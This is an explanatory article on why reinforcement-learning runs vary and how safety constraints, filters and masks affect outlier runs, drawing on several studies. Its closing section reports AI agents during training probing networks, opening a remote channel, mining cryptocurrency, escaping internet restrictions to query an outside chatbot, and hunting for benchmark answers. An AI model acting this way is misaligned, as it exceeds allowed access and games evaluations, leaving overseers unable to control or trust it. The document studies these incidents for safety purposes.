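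**More runs or more test episodes.** Testing each policy for longer is cheaper than training more agents, but it often helps less. Bjorck and colleagues split the variance of the measured average into two parts:

variance = A/R + S/(R × E)

On a walking task, the variance between runs was about 80,000 and the variance between episodes of the same policy was only 1,900, so going from 10 to 100 test episodes per run would barely lower the standard deviation of the average. On a task of reaching for a target, the variance between episodes was about 176,000 and the variance between runs was 35,000, but the same increase in testing would still lower the standard deviation by only 16%.

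### Plotting every curve

The usual plot shows the average return at each point in training, with a shaded band around it. If three runs in ten stay at 0 and the other seven reach 900, the average curve ends at 630, although no run ends near that value.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and these failures clustered outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. The distribution of returns often had two peaks or a long tail, and only about 32% of the results were compatible with a normal distribution in a standard test.

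Confidence intervals and standard errors are even less suitable as measures of spread, because they describe uncertainty about the average. They shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows, however much the runs differ.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every curve faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. Their plots remain readable with 100 curves. With five runs the percentiles mean little, but plotting all five curves is still better than plotting a band.

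### Reporting spread, tail and count

No single number measures both ordinary variation and failures. The table extends the earlier example to other failure rates. Failed runs have a return of 0, and the returns of successful runs are normally distributed with mean 900 and standard deviation 50. The interquartile mean is the average return of the middle half of the runs, and the interquartile range is the difference between the highest and lowest returns in that half.

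| Failed runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile mean | Interquartile range | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 50 | 900 | 67 | 164 | 812 |
| 4% | 864 | 183 | 897 | 71 | 197 | 481 |
| 10% | 810 | 274 | 892 | 78 | 980 | 0 |
| 30% | 630 | 415 | 784 | 918 | 973 | 0 |

The interquartile range barely moves until more than a quarter of the runs fail, and then it jumps. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which Tanaka and Mahmood recommend, jumps once more than 5% fail. The standard deviation changes with every failure, but an increase could mean either that a few runs failed or that all the runs differ more.

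Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring spread and risk separately. Their measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst results, such as the worst 10%. They apply both ideas in three settings:

| | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Interquartile range of the changes in return, in a sliding window | Average of the worst sudden drops, and of the worst falls from an earlier peak |
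| Between runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | Average final return of the worst runs |
| One finished policy | Interquartile range across episodes | Average return of the worst episodes |

Measuring changes in return rather than return itself removes the upward trend, so a run that improves steadily doesn't count as unstable. Smoothing the curves before comparing runs keeps oscillation within a run from adding to the measured variance between runs. The designer has to fix the window, the smoothing and the length of training in advance, because all three affect the results. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses versions of these measures to compare reward functions.

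Chan and colleagues tested the measures on simulated robots, with 30 runs per algorithm and task. SAC and TD3 had similar median returns, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable. Median return is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and an algorithm that trains reliably may still produce an unreliable policy.

Researchers use a permutation test to check whether two arms differ on one of these measures. They pool the runs from both arms, randomly split them into two new groups and calculate the difference between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. If the question is only about spread, they should first subtract each arm's median from its runs, because a difference in average return may otherwise trigger the test. They should also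 correct for testing many measures, since on average one in twenty measures with no real difference will pass a 5% test by luck.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean for ranking algorithms over a whole set of tasks with only a few runs each. On 26 Atari games, they found that the more common median score needed 50 to 100 runs for trustworthy comparisons, while most papers used three to ten. The interquartile mean needs fewer because it pools the runs from all the tasks and discards the top and bottom quarters. But failed runs are in the bottom quarter, so Bjorck and colleagues rejected the measure for their study of outliers. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which does show the failures.

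When testing a constraint, it is sensible to report at least the median return, the interquartile range for ordinary spread, the CVaR for the tail, and the outlier count with the total number of runs, since "3 of 40" is more informative than "7.5%". The median return is needed because an arm in which every run fails also has almost no variance.

### What made runs fail

The study by Bjorck and colleagues is useful because it traces outliers to a cause. From a standard set of 21 tasks, they chose the five with the highest variance relative to return, excluding one near-duplicate. As described in the first section, a few runs on the walking task failed early, and most of those never recovered.

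They first suspected that some runs failed because of unlucky starting weights or early exploration. For each task, they made ten combinations of starting weights and early experience and trained two runs from each, with all later randomness independent. If some starts were bad, the two runs would tend to fail together, but the correlation between paired runs was close to zero. Ten pairs per task could miss a modest effect, but they should have been enough to detect starts that usually made a run fail.

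When some of a trained agent's actions were replaced with random ones, its return declined gradually, so the tasks do not require unusually precise behaviour. Variance remained high even when the image-processing layers started with weights from a successful run or received extra training on images.

In the failed runs, the policy stayed saturated throughout training. The agent's last layer applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the input to tanh is far from zero, the action sits at one end of the range and the slope is almost zero, so the policy gets almost no training signal. All the runs started in this state, but most left it. Projection filters can block the training signal in a similar way.

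This pattern alone would not prove that saturation caused the failures. Bjorck and colleagues therefore tried to prevent it, with ten seeds per method:

| Method | Average return, five tasks | Average standard deviation, five tasks | Return, walking | Standard deviation, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 405 | 181 | 769 | 350 |
| Penalty on large inputs to tanh | 468 | 100 | 956 | 15 |
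| Normalised features, policy and critic | 568 | 92 | 962 | 7 |
| Gradient clipping (limit of 10) | 326 | 197 | 679 | 426 |
| Spectral normalisation | 279 | 105 | 776 | 128 |

The penalty and the normalisation, which rescales the last layer's inputs to a fixed length, both act directly on the large values, and they almost eliminated the variance on the walking task. Gradient clipping, a popular general remedy for instability, did not help. Spectral normalisation cut the average standard deviation by over 40% but also lowered the average return by almost a third, so the runs were more consistent partly because the agents learned less.

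Combining the two successful remedies with extra image training lowered the average standard deviation from 181 to 82 over 40 seeds. The remaining variance came largely from tasks with rare rewards. The agent trained its critic on the lower of two value estimates, so on these tasks an estimate stuck at zero could hold the other down. Averaging the two estimates instead helped. With this change and longer image training, the average standard deviation over all 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. The 16 added tasks had ten seeds each. An earlier version of the combined agent did worse than the original agent on two of these tasks.

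The remedy doesn't work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood found that similar normalisation narrowed the spread between PPO runs but left SAC mostly unchanged or more variable. Still, outliers can have a numerical cause unrelated to safety, so apparently unlucky seeds may point to a fault that the designer can fix.

### Outliers that the return does not show

Agents from different training runs can earn equally good returns and still behave differently in new situations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a small maze, changing only the seed. They then tested each agent on 11 choices between two objects, such as a white gem and a yellow line, using 1,000 mazes for each choice.

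Some agents behaved unlike any of the others. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Neither would stand out in an ordinary learning curve, because the differences appeared only with objects absent from training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that such outliers occur in about 1 in 500 runs. A particular behaviour that rare has an 8% chance of appearing in 40 runs, and about 1,500 runs are needed for a 95% chance. However, they searched a large table of results with several outlier-detection methods, and a wide enough search will find something unique about many agents. Their study shows that seeds alone can produce strange behaviour, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as strange. For safety, it is more practical to test every policy that might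 be deployed in unfamiliar situations, whatever its learning curve looks like.

### A fair test of a constraint

An agent that always has a filter differs from one that never does in both how it trained and what protects it during the test. A two-by-two design separates these effects by testing each agent with and without the filter.

| | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
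| Trained without the filter | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Filter added after training |
| Trained with the filter | What the policy itself has learned | Filter always on |

If the filter will stay after deployment, which is the case Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues focus on, the relevant comparison is within the right-hand column. If the designer plans to remove it, the comparison is within the left-hand column. The difference between the two cells of the bottom row shows how much the agent depends on the filter. The design needs only two sets of training runs, because the designer can test every finished policy with and without the filter.

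Outliers need to be counted both with and without the filter, because a filter can hide a failed policy by correcting most of its actions, as it did for the drone agents whose returns collapsed when the filter was removed. For the same reason, comparing a filtered agent's learning curve directly with an unfiltered one's is misleading. Saving the policy at regular intervals and testing each copy with and without the filter gives comparable curves.

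Tests without the safety filter are best run in a simulator. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) runs 100 unfiltered episodes for each of 75 trained policies. A policy with no collisions in 100 episodes could still have a collision rate of about 3%.

The constrained agent and the baseline need the same number of tuning attempts. If a researcher tries 25 settings for the constraint and keeps the best, it will look about two standard errors better than a typical setting, even if the settings make no difference. The final comparison needs new seeds so that the luck involved in choosing a setting doesn't bias the result. The baseline should also include simple fixes for known numerical faults. Otherwise, the constraint could get credit for fixing saturation that normalisation would also have fixed.

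The algorithms being compared also have to use the same rule for picking the final policy. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the best score during training instead of the final score could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms.

Both arms of a comparison should have the same starting states, time limit and rule for ending an episode, because episode length affects violation rates and returns. Suppose one agent breaks the safety rule once, which ends its episode after 50 steps, while another breaks it five times in an episode that runs for the full 1,000 steps. The second agent has five times as many violations per episode, but the first has four times as many per step. If violations end episodes, a filter that prevents them will lengthen episodes and can raise the return per episode even if the agent acts no better. Both arms should also train for the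 same number of steps, with computing time reported separately.

### Counting violations during training

The simplest record of unsafe exploration is the running total of unsafe steps, plotted for each run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports violations this way, over five seeds. Dividing the total by the number of training steps gives the cost rate, which can be compared across runs of different lengths.

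A total cannot distinguish twenty brief touches of a forbidden zone from one stay of twenty steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* therefore adds a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, it takes the longest unbroken streak of costly steps and divides it by the episode's length. It then takes the highest of these values in each batch of episodes and averages over the batches:

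EMCC = average over batches of [highest value in the batch of (longest streak / episode length)]

In a 50-step episode, a longest streak of eight unsafe steps scores 0.16 and a streak of three scores 0.06, even if the total cost is the same. Calculating the score separately for each third of training prevents good behaviour later from offsetting a dangerous start. Averaging only the worst batches gives a CVaR version of the score.

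EMCC depends on batch size and episode length. Because it takes the highest value in a batch, larger batches look worse. If 10% of episodes contain a long streak, a batch of one episode has a 10% chance of including one, while a batch of ten has a 65% chance. The original experiments used three seeds and collected ten episodes per epoch for on-policy algorithms but only one for off-policy algorithms. If a batch means an epoch, that difference alone could make the on-policy algorithms look more dangerous. EMCC also divides streak length by episode length, so a five-step streak scores 0.5 in an episode that ends after ten steps and 0.005 in one that lasts 1,000.

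Both arms should therefore use batches of the same size, and the report should include the longest streak in steps or seconds. Whether long streaks are worse depends on the hazard. A motor may tolerate brief but not prolonged overheating, whereas a collision does its damage in a single step. For collisions, the number of separate incidents and their severity matter more than the length of the streak.

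## What experiments show about constraints and variance between runs

In several experiments, a constraint made learning curves smoother, but few of them measured whether repeated runs became more alike. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of traffic lights, in which two out of five runs got stuck under one kind of safety filter and none did under another.

### Traffic lights

In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) trained PPO to control a simulated intersection in Lemgo, Germany. The agent chooses among eight phases, each a combination of red and green lights. Safety rules determine which phase can follow which, and how soon. For example, one phase that lets pedestrians cross must last at least 10 seconds. The reward is negative and falls as queues, waiting times and stops increase, so values closer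 to zero are better.

They compared three controllers:

- Safety layer: the agent can request any phase. If the request is illegal, the layer keeps the current phase, or moves on if that phase has reached its maximum duration.
- Safety mask: the agent can choose only legal phases.
- Extended mask: the mask also blocks some legal changes that would irritate drivers, such as stopping a stream of cars and then releasing it again before any cross traffic has moved.

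Each controller had five training runs, with the same five seeds. With the safety layer, two runs got stuck at a reward of around −3,000 per episode, while the other three reached about −1,800. None of the ten masked runs got stuck. The table shows each trained agent's rewards in ten further test simulations.

| | Mean reward, all five runs | Mean reward, best three runs | Standard deviation between runs |
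|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | −962.5 | −749.1 | 263.3 |
| Safety mask | −720.7 | −707.1 | 23.0 |
| Extended mask | −756.9 | −749.6 | 9.4 |

The two stuck runs account for almost all of the safety layer's variance. Without them, its standard deviation would be about 7, lower than the safety mask's. The mask therefore seems to have prevented failures without making the successful runs more alike, although three successful runs are too few to be sure.

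Five runs per controller are also too few to rule out luck. If the type of controller made no difference, both stuck runs would fall among the five with the safety layer about 10% of the time. The gap between the two masks could also be luck. If returns were normally distributed and the true variances were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in about 11% of experiments.

Masking made some results less consistent. The longest wait for pedestrians ranged from 14.8 to 21.5 seconds across runs with the safety mask, because some agents favoured cars much more than others did. With the safety layer, its standard deviation was only 0.4 seconds. Rewards also fell sharply early in training with both masks, to about −10,500 in the worst run, but not with the safety layer. Müller and Sabatelli leave the cause of this drop to future research.

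All three controllers excluded illegal phases, so the experiment compares ways of excluding actions and has no unconstrained group. The agents in the two stuck runs failed even though they never carried out an illegal phase change. Excluding illegal phases therefore doesn't prevent outliers by itself, and the safety layer may have caused these two.

### Experiments with steadier curves

*Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Chehreghani, 2021) presents a method for steering an agent towards actions that an engineer already knows are right. In the Lunar Lander game, for example, a rocket has to land gently, so the agent should fire the main engine if it is falling too fast. The designer picks a set of states and sets a minimum probability for the right action in each. The algorithm then calculates how much artificial return to add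 for those actions so that the policy meets the minimum.

Varga and colleagues trained agents with ten random seeds. The constrained agents could land after a few episodes, and after 500 episodes their average reward was just below the pass mark of 200. Agents trained with double deep Q-learning and no constraints took about ten times as long to learn but finished with slightly higher scores. The researchers report that the constraints reduced both oscillation and variance between seeds, but give no figure for either.

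The two groups also used different learning algorithms. The constrained agents had a very wide network and a very low learning rate, and either could make training steadier without any constraint. A better comparison would have switched the constraints off and left everything else unchanged.

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents in two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, and a safety critic learns to estimate the chance that an action will lead to a failure. In the second, the agent learns a harder task while the critic masks actions with an estimated risk above a threshold, usually 0.1. A Lagrange multiplier also discourages the policy from proposing such actions.

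In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. In the second phase, the robot fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often without it. Without the critic, the learning curve also had large drops, which the researchers attribute mainly to the agent trying new policies, some of which were unsafe and ended episodes early.

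This comparison is fairer than the one on the lunar lander, because the agents without the critic used the same underlying algorithm and practised the easier task first. But it only shows less oscillation within a run. It doesn't show less variance between runs, and the paper doesn't state the number of seeds. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, agents with the critic dropped it less often but earned less reward, because they were too cautious.

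*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) tests a filter that predicts whether nearby drivers are about to change lanes and replaces any action that would lead to a collision. In 1,500 simulated trips, the agent with the filter had no collisions. An agent without it had 129, or 8.6% of trips, although the paper elsewhere gives the rate as about 14.5%. Both agents eventually reached similar rewards, but the unfiltered agent's rewards kept fluctuating because it still crashed occasionally.

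Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their claim of more stable learning is about oscillation within a run. Their perfect safety record is also a best case, because the simulated drivers followed the same decision model that the filter used to predict them. The researchers fitted this model to one person's driving, and it matched only 83% of that person's decisions.

*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) compared two reward functions, one with a penalty for safety violations and one without. A simulated robot arm had to push a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance, and pressing too hard counted as a collision and ended the episode. The researchers trained eight versions of the agent, which differed in how many controller settings they could adjust, with three runs for each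 combination of version and reward function.

Agents with the penalty learned faster and had less noisy curves. Across the eight versions, they averaged 267 collisions per run, 31% fewer than the 386 without it. The reduction varied widely, with collisions falling from 392 to 183 in one version but only from 457 to 451 in another.

The plots show the average of the three runs with a shaded band of one standard deviation, so they don't show whether any single run failed. The curves are also smoothed, which hides some of the oscillation. Still, the penalty lowers the return of the agents that receive it, so the different scoring alone doesn't explain why their returns are higher.

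### An experiment with little change

Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to reach random positions while a person worked beside it (*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*). The agent chooses a movement five times per second, and a safety filter checks it 250 times per second. The filter ensures that the arm can always stop before the person could touch it, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second.

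The filter prevented every dangerous collision, while the unfiltered arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes. By the end of training, both agents succeeded in about 65% of episodes, though the unfiltered agent learned slightly faster. Most of the filtered agent's failures were probably unavoidable. In about 10% of its episodes the person walked into the stationary arm, and in another 25% the arm ran out of time, usually because the person was blocking the goal.

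In a second task, the person stood on the shortest route to the goal. The unfiltered agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the goal, while the filtered agent learned to go around the person. Thumm and Althoff also tried to improve the unfiltered agent with a large penalty for collisions and more frequent decisions, without success.

Both results concern average performance. The paper reports neither the number of seeds nor any measure of variance between runs, so it doesn't show whether the filter made runs more consistent on either task.

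The table lists what each study reports about repeated runs. Only the traffic-light results identify the runs that failed.

| Study | Comparison | Runs per group | Evidence on variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Sabatelli | Safety layer or mask | 5 | Every curve and final result. Two of five runs stuck with the layer, none of ten with a mask |
| Varga and colleagues | Constrained agent or a different algorithm | 10 | Curves for ten seeds and a claim of lower variance, without a figure |
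| Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues | Penalty or none | 3 | Average curve with a shaded band, no count of outliers |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Safety critic or none | Not stated | Learning curves, no count of outliers |
| Thumm and Althoff | Filter or none | Not stated | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Filter or none | No repeats reported | None |

### Why a constraint might make training steadier

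If accidents end episodes, a filter that prevents them makes episodes last longer, so the agent can learn from what comes afterwards. Suppose an untrained agent has a 5% chance of an accident at every step and must survive 50 steps to reach the first reward. Without a filter, only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of its episodes last that long. About 9% of runs would have no such episode among their first 30, so they would start with much less useful experience than the others. The filter gives every run a chance to find the reward.

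This explanation fits the robot arm results well. When the person blocked the direct route, collisions kept ending the unfiltered agent's episodes, and the filter helped a lot. When the goals were random, the unfiltered agent could reach many of them, and the filter made little difference to the success rate.

Müller and Sabatelli think their masks helped because having fewer actions to choose from made exploration more efficient. The way the safety layer handles illegal requests may matter just as much. Suppose three of the eight traffic-light phases are legal, including the current one. Without a mask, an untrained agent that picks phases at random will request the current phase one time in eight and an illegal phase five times in eight. The safety layer responds to an illegal request by keeping the current phase, so the lights stay the same 75% of the time. With the mask, the agent stays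 in the current phase only a third of the time, so it tries the other two legal phases much more often.

The mask also restricts PPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, to legal phases. Without a mask, the agent can earn the bonus by spreading its requests over illegal phases, which adds no useful exploration.

The set of allowed actions can grow during an episode. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) apply this idea to software that chooses exercises for students. Their mask makes a topic available only when the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is above a threshold, so the agent cannot offer calculus to a student who hasn't learned algebra. On data from two learning platforms, average mastery gains were 18.3% and 54.0% higher than with other methods. These higher averages don't show that results varied less between training runs, because a constraint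 can shift every run's result by the same amount.

**There are fewer extreme returns.** In the lane-changing task, a collision costs 2,000 points, while driving at the ideal speed earns 10 points per step. If 8.6% of trips end in a collision, the penalty alone gives the return a standard deviation of

2,000 × √(0.086 × 0.914) ≈ 560

from one trip to the next. Even an average over 100 trips would vary by about 56 points. A filter that prevents every collision removes this variation from the learning curve, whether or not the agent drives any better the rest of the time.

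Large penalties can also destabilise training by causing large updates to the network. But this can't fully explain the smoother curve in this experiment, because Chen and colleagues also trained the filtered agent on the penalties, storing each action the filter blocked as if it had caused a collision.

A designer can separate these effects by plotting the return without the penalty. If the unfiltered curve becomes as smooth as the filtered one, the constraint mostly just removed the penalties from the plot. If it still has large swings, the accidents were probably also disrupting learning.

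A filter that prevents nearly all accidents also makes the number of accidents more consistent between runs, because a count cannot go below zero. If the unfiltered car had an independent 8.6% chance of a collision on each of 1,500 trips, repeated runs would average about 129 collisions, with a standard deviation of 11. With a perfect filter, both figures would be zero. This improves safety, but returns could still vary widely between the filtered runs.

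### How a constraint can make runs differ more

A filter that blocks too much can stop the agent from learning, as happened when full suppression made training diverge for the guide robot. If the filter is fixed and leaves no way to complete the task, every run fails, so results vary little between runs. Results vary more when the filter leaves only a narrow way to complete the task, which some runs find and others miss.

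A learned filter adds randomness because the network that estimates safety also starts with random weights and learns from different experience in each run. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their critic overestimated risk early in training and would have rejected most safe actions, so they changed how they trained it. Without such a correction, the critic might improve in some runs but keep rejecting safe actions in others. If it permanently blocks the task in one run out of ten and the other runs earn about 900, the standard deviation rises from 50 to 274, as the previous section showed.

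The threshold can also cause runs to differ from one another. In one of the safety critic's tasks, an agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route. Across trials, it consistently took the long route with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. But if the threshold were close to the bridge's actual risk, small errors in the critic's estimate could lead the agent to cross the bridge in some runs and take the long route in others.

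An oscillating Lagrange multiplier can turn oscillation within each run into variance between runs. In the earlier example of the ledge, the probability p of taking the shortcut swung between about 0.04 and 0.36. The expected reward is 6 + 4p, so it swung between 6.16 and 7.44. Random differences usually put the runs out of step. If they stop at random points of the swing, the standard deviation between their final rewards is

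0.64 / √2 ≈ 0.45

where 0.64 is half the distance between the highest and lowest rewards. About half of the final policies would also break the limit on falls. Averaging the results of several saved policies from each run would remove most of this variance, but whoever deploys the agent still has to choose a policy.

### Which outliers can a constraint remove?

A constraint can prevent an outlier run if the run would have failed because of unsafe exploration. For example, the agent may keep having accidents before it finds any reward, or enter a state it cannot return from. A soft constraint prevents such failures less reliably than excluding unsafe behavior does, because it takes effect only after some accidents.

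A constraint is unlikely to help if a run failed for numerical reasons, such as the network saturation described in the previous section, because preventing dangerous actions will not restore the training signal.

Unsafe exploration and saturation can both cause failures in the same group of runs. Suppose 20% of unconstrained runs fail, 12% from unsafe exploration and 8% from saturation, with no overlap. A perfect safety filter would lower the failure rate to 8%. If failed runs earn 0 and successful runs earn 900 on average, with a standard deviation of 50 among the successful runs, the overall standard deviation would drop from 363 to 249. Normalising the network's features might remove the remaining failures more easily than a stricter filter. Detecting the fall from 20% to 8% would take about 130 runs per group.

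The logs of failed runs can help identify the cause. If episodes became much shorter just before the return collapsed, unsafe exploration is a plausible explanation. If episodes kept their normal length and the policy's outputs stayed at their limits from the start, a numerical problem is more likely. When the collapse happens later in training, the designer can test this by restarting several times from a policy saved shortly before the collapse, with the filter on in half of the restarts. If only the unfiltered restarts fail, the constraint probably prevents the cause of the collapse.

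In the traffic-light experiment, both agents that got stuck had a filter that blocked every illegal action, so executing illegal actions can't have been the cause. The likely causes are the way the safety layer replaced the actions they chose, a fault in the learning algorithm, or chance.

### Variance among safe policies

Even a perfect constraint leaves many safe policies, and these can have very different returns. If the lowest and highest expected returns among the allowed policies are a and b, the standard deviation between runs can be at most

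(b − a) / 2

which happens when half of the runs end at each extreme. On the ledge, a policy that always waits earns 0 and one that always takes the shortcut earns 10, so the maximum standard deviation is 5. Excluding the shortcut lowers the highest reward to 6 and the maximum standard deviation to 3.

This limits how much runs can vary, but the actual variance depends on which policies the agents learn. The table lists four possible outcomes of excluding the shortcut.

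| | Without exclusion | With exclusion | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run learns the best policy | All take the shortcut | All take the path | 10 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Half of the runs get stuck either way | Half take the shortcut, half wait | Half take the path, half wait | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 |
| Runs disagree only about the ledge | Half take the shortcut, half take the path | All take the path | 8 → 6 | 2 → 0 |
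| The filter disrupts exploration | All take the shortcut | Half take the path, half wait | 10 → 3 | 0 → 3 |

When half of the runs get stuck with or without the constraint, adding it lowers the standard deviation by 40%, but just as many runs fail. The constraint only reduces the difference between successful and failed runs. When runs differ only in what the agent does at the ledge, the constraint does make the agents behave more alike, because it removes the action that only some of them took.

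Dividing the standard deviation by the mean helps reveal a change of scale. When half of the runs get stuck, this relative spread is 100% both before and after exclusion. In the traffic-light experiment, it was 27% with the safety layer, 3% with the safety mask and 1% with the extended mask, so the improvement was much more than a change of scale.

Relative spread can also be misleading, because a reward often has no natural zero. On the ledge, when half of the runs get stuck, the relative spread is 100% both with and without the constraint. Adding 10 to every reward would not change which policy is best, but it would lower the relative spread to 33% without the constraint and 23% with it, so the constraint would appear to have helped. Counting the stuck runs avoids this problem.

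### The cost of identifying unsafe actions

These examples assume that the filter can already identify unsafe actions. If the agent has to learn to identify them by trial and error, that learning causes accidents and adds variance.

Suppose the robot stops taking the shortcut after its first fall. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a fall, the first fall takes 10 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. About one run in ten has a fall on the first attempt, while 12% have none in the first 20. The robot therefore starts avoiding the ledge at very different times in different runs, whereas a filter with the rule built in makes it avoid the ledge from the start in every run.

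Rarer accidents take longer to discover. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling on each attempt, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to discover the danger.

Unsafe exploration can still occur in the first phase, while the safety critic is learning. For the walking robot, this phase lasted 500,000 steps, as long as the second. Suppose the robot falls 15% of the time in the first phase with or without the critic. In the second phase, the critic lowers the rate by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%. Over both phases, the rate drops by only one-third, from 15% to 10%. The critic is therefore most useful if the first phase takes place in a simulator or if several later tasks can reuse it.

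A safety critic trained by trial and error can also miss dangers. It discounts later failures, by default multiplying the risk by 0.7 for each step of delay. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps therefore scores 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the critic allows the action. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit, but they define that limit using the same discount. The proof also assumes that the critic is perfectly accurate and was trained on data covering every situation the agent will meet, which is unlikely in practice.

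A designer can avoid these accidents by supplying the rule, as with the traffic lights and the order of school topics. If the rule is wrong, it will cause the same mistakes in every run. For example, if the lane-changing filter wrongly predicts how a certain kind of driver will behave, ten runs with different seeds could all learn to rely on that prediction. Their learning curves might be nearly identical, so the low variance between runs would not reveal the error.

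## Unsafe exploration in the training of language-model agents

Nobody can list the safe actions of a language model with tools the way an engineer can list the legal phases of a traffic light. Such an agent acts by writing commands for a computer to run, search queries, or messages to people and other agents. If a model picks each piece of text, or token, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens. Whether a command is safe also depends on where it runs and what came before. Deleting a folder may be harmless on a test machine but cause serious damage on a company's server, and several commands that are harmless individually can together break into a system.

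No one has a verifier that rejects every unsafe action by a language-model agent, so developers test these agents on sample scenarios, which don't cover every situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

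*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained an agent called ROME using a familiar three-stage learning loop. First, the agent writes an action, receives an observation and carries on for many turns. A scoring program then gives the whole episode a single reward, and finally the algorithm updates the model's weights. Because training involves so many episodes, rare behaviour turns up. If one episode in 100,000 contains an unsafe attempt, a million episodes contain about ten.

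### Limiting what the agent can reach

Developers can't check every command in advance, so they mostly exclude unsafe actions by limiting what a command can affect. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The platform behind ROME gives each task its own sandbox and network rules, so that a crash or a damaged file affects only that sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that run inside virtual machines, on a network that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

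This resembles a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions with doing nothing, except that nobody has verified the safe set. The protection works only if the software has no fault that the agent can find. The agent also learns from a failed command that one route is blocked, and it can try another. The Road Runner agent needed 16 million frames to find a gap in its filter by chance, while a language model can write a program to look for one.

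Limits on what an agent can access can provoke unsafe exploration if they make the task impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways. Anthropic also found that training environments that allow cheating, or that are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In robotics, by contrast, a safety filter that blocks too much usually just stops the robot from learning.

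### Unsafe actions during training

ROME's unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's incident of 20 September are examples of unsafe exploration in training. Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 fall outside this category because they happened during evaluations, when developers were testing models rather than updating their weights. These include the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Both companies paused some training in response.

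**ROME.** During training at Alibaba, the agent probed internal networks, opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt contained instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it. The team began investigating after its firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over multiple runs, and their timestamps matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

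The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent started the traffic. They are weaker evidence for the team's explanation that the behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning, because a model might occasionally behave this way before that training. Running the same tasks with the earlier model would help show whether this one did.

The training curves had shown no sign of the problem. In response, the team built tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with example solutions that avoid them, and used both in later training.

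**OpenAI, 20 September.** Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report at length. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to have live internet access. When its searches returned unrelated results, it guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark's data. When that failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and got an outside chatbot to answer a test question. It then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

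OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also stopped training that model for good, although it said the reward already included a suitable penalty for such behaviour. The penalty had not prevented the attempt, as one would expect from a signal that works only after the agent has acted.

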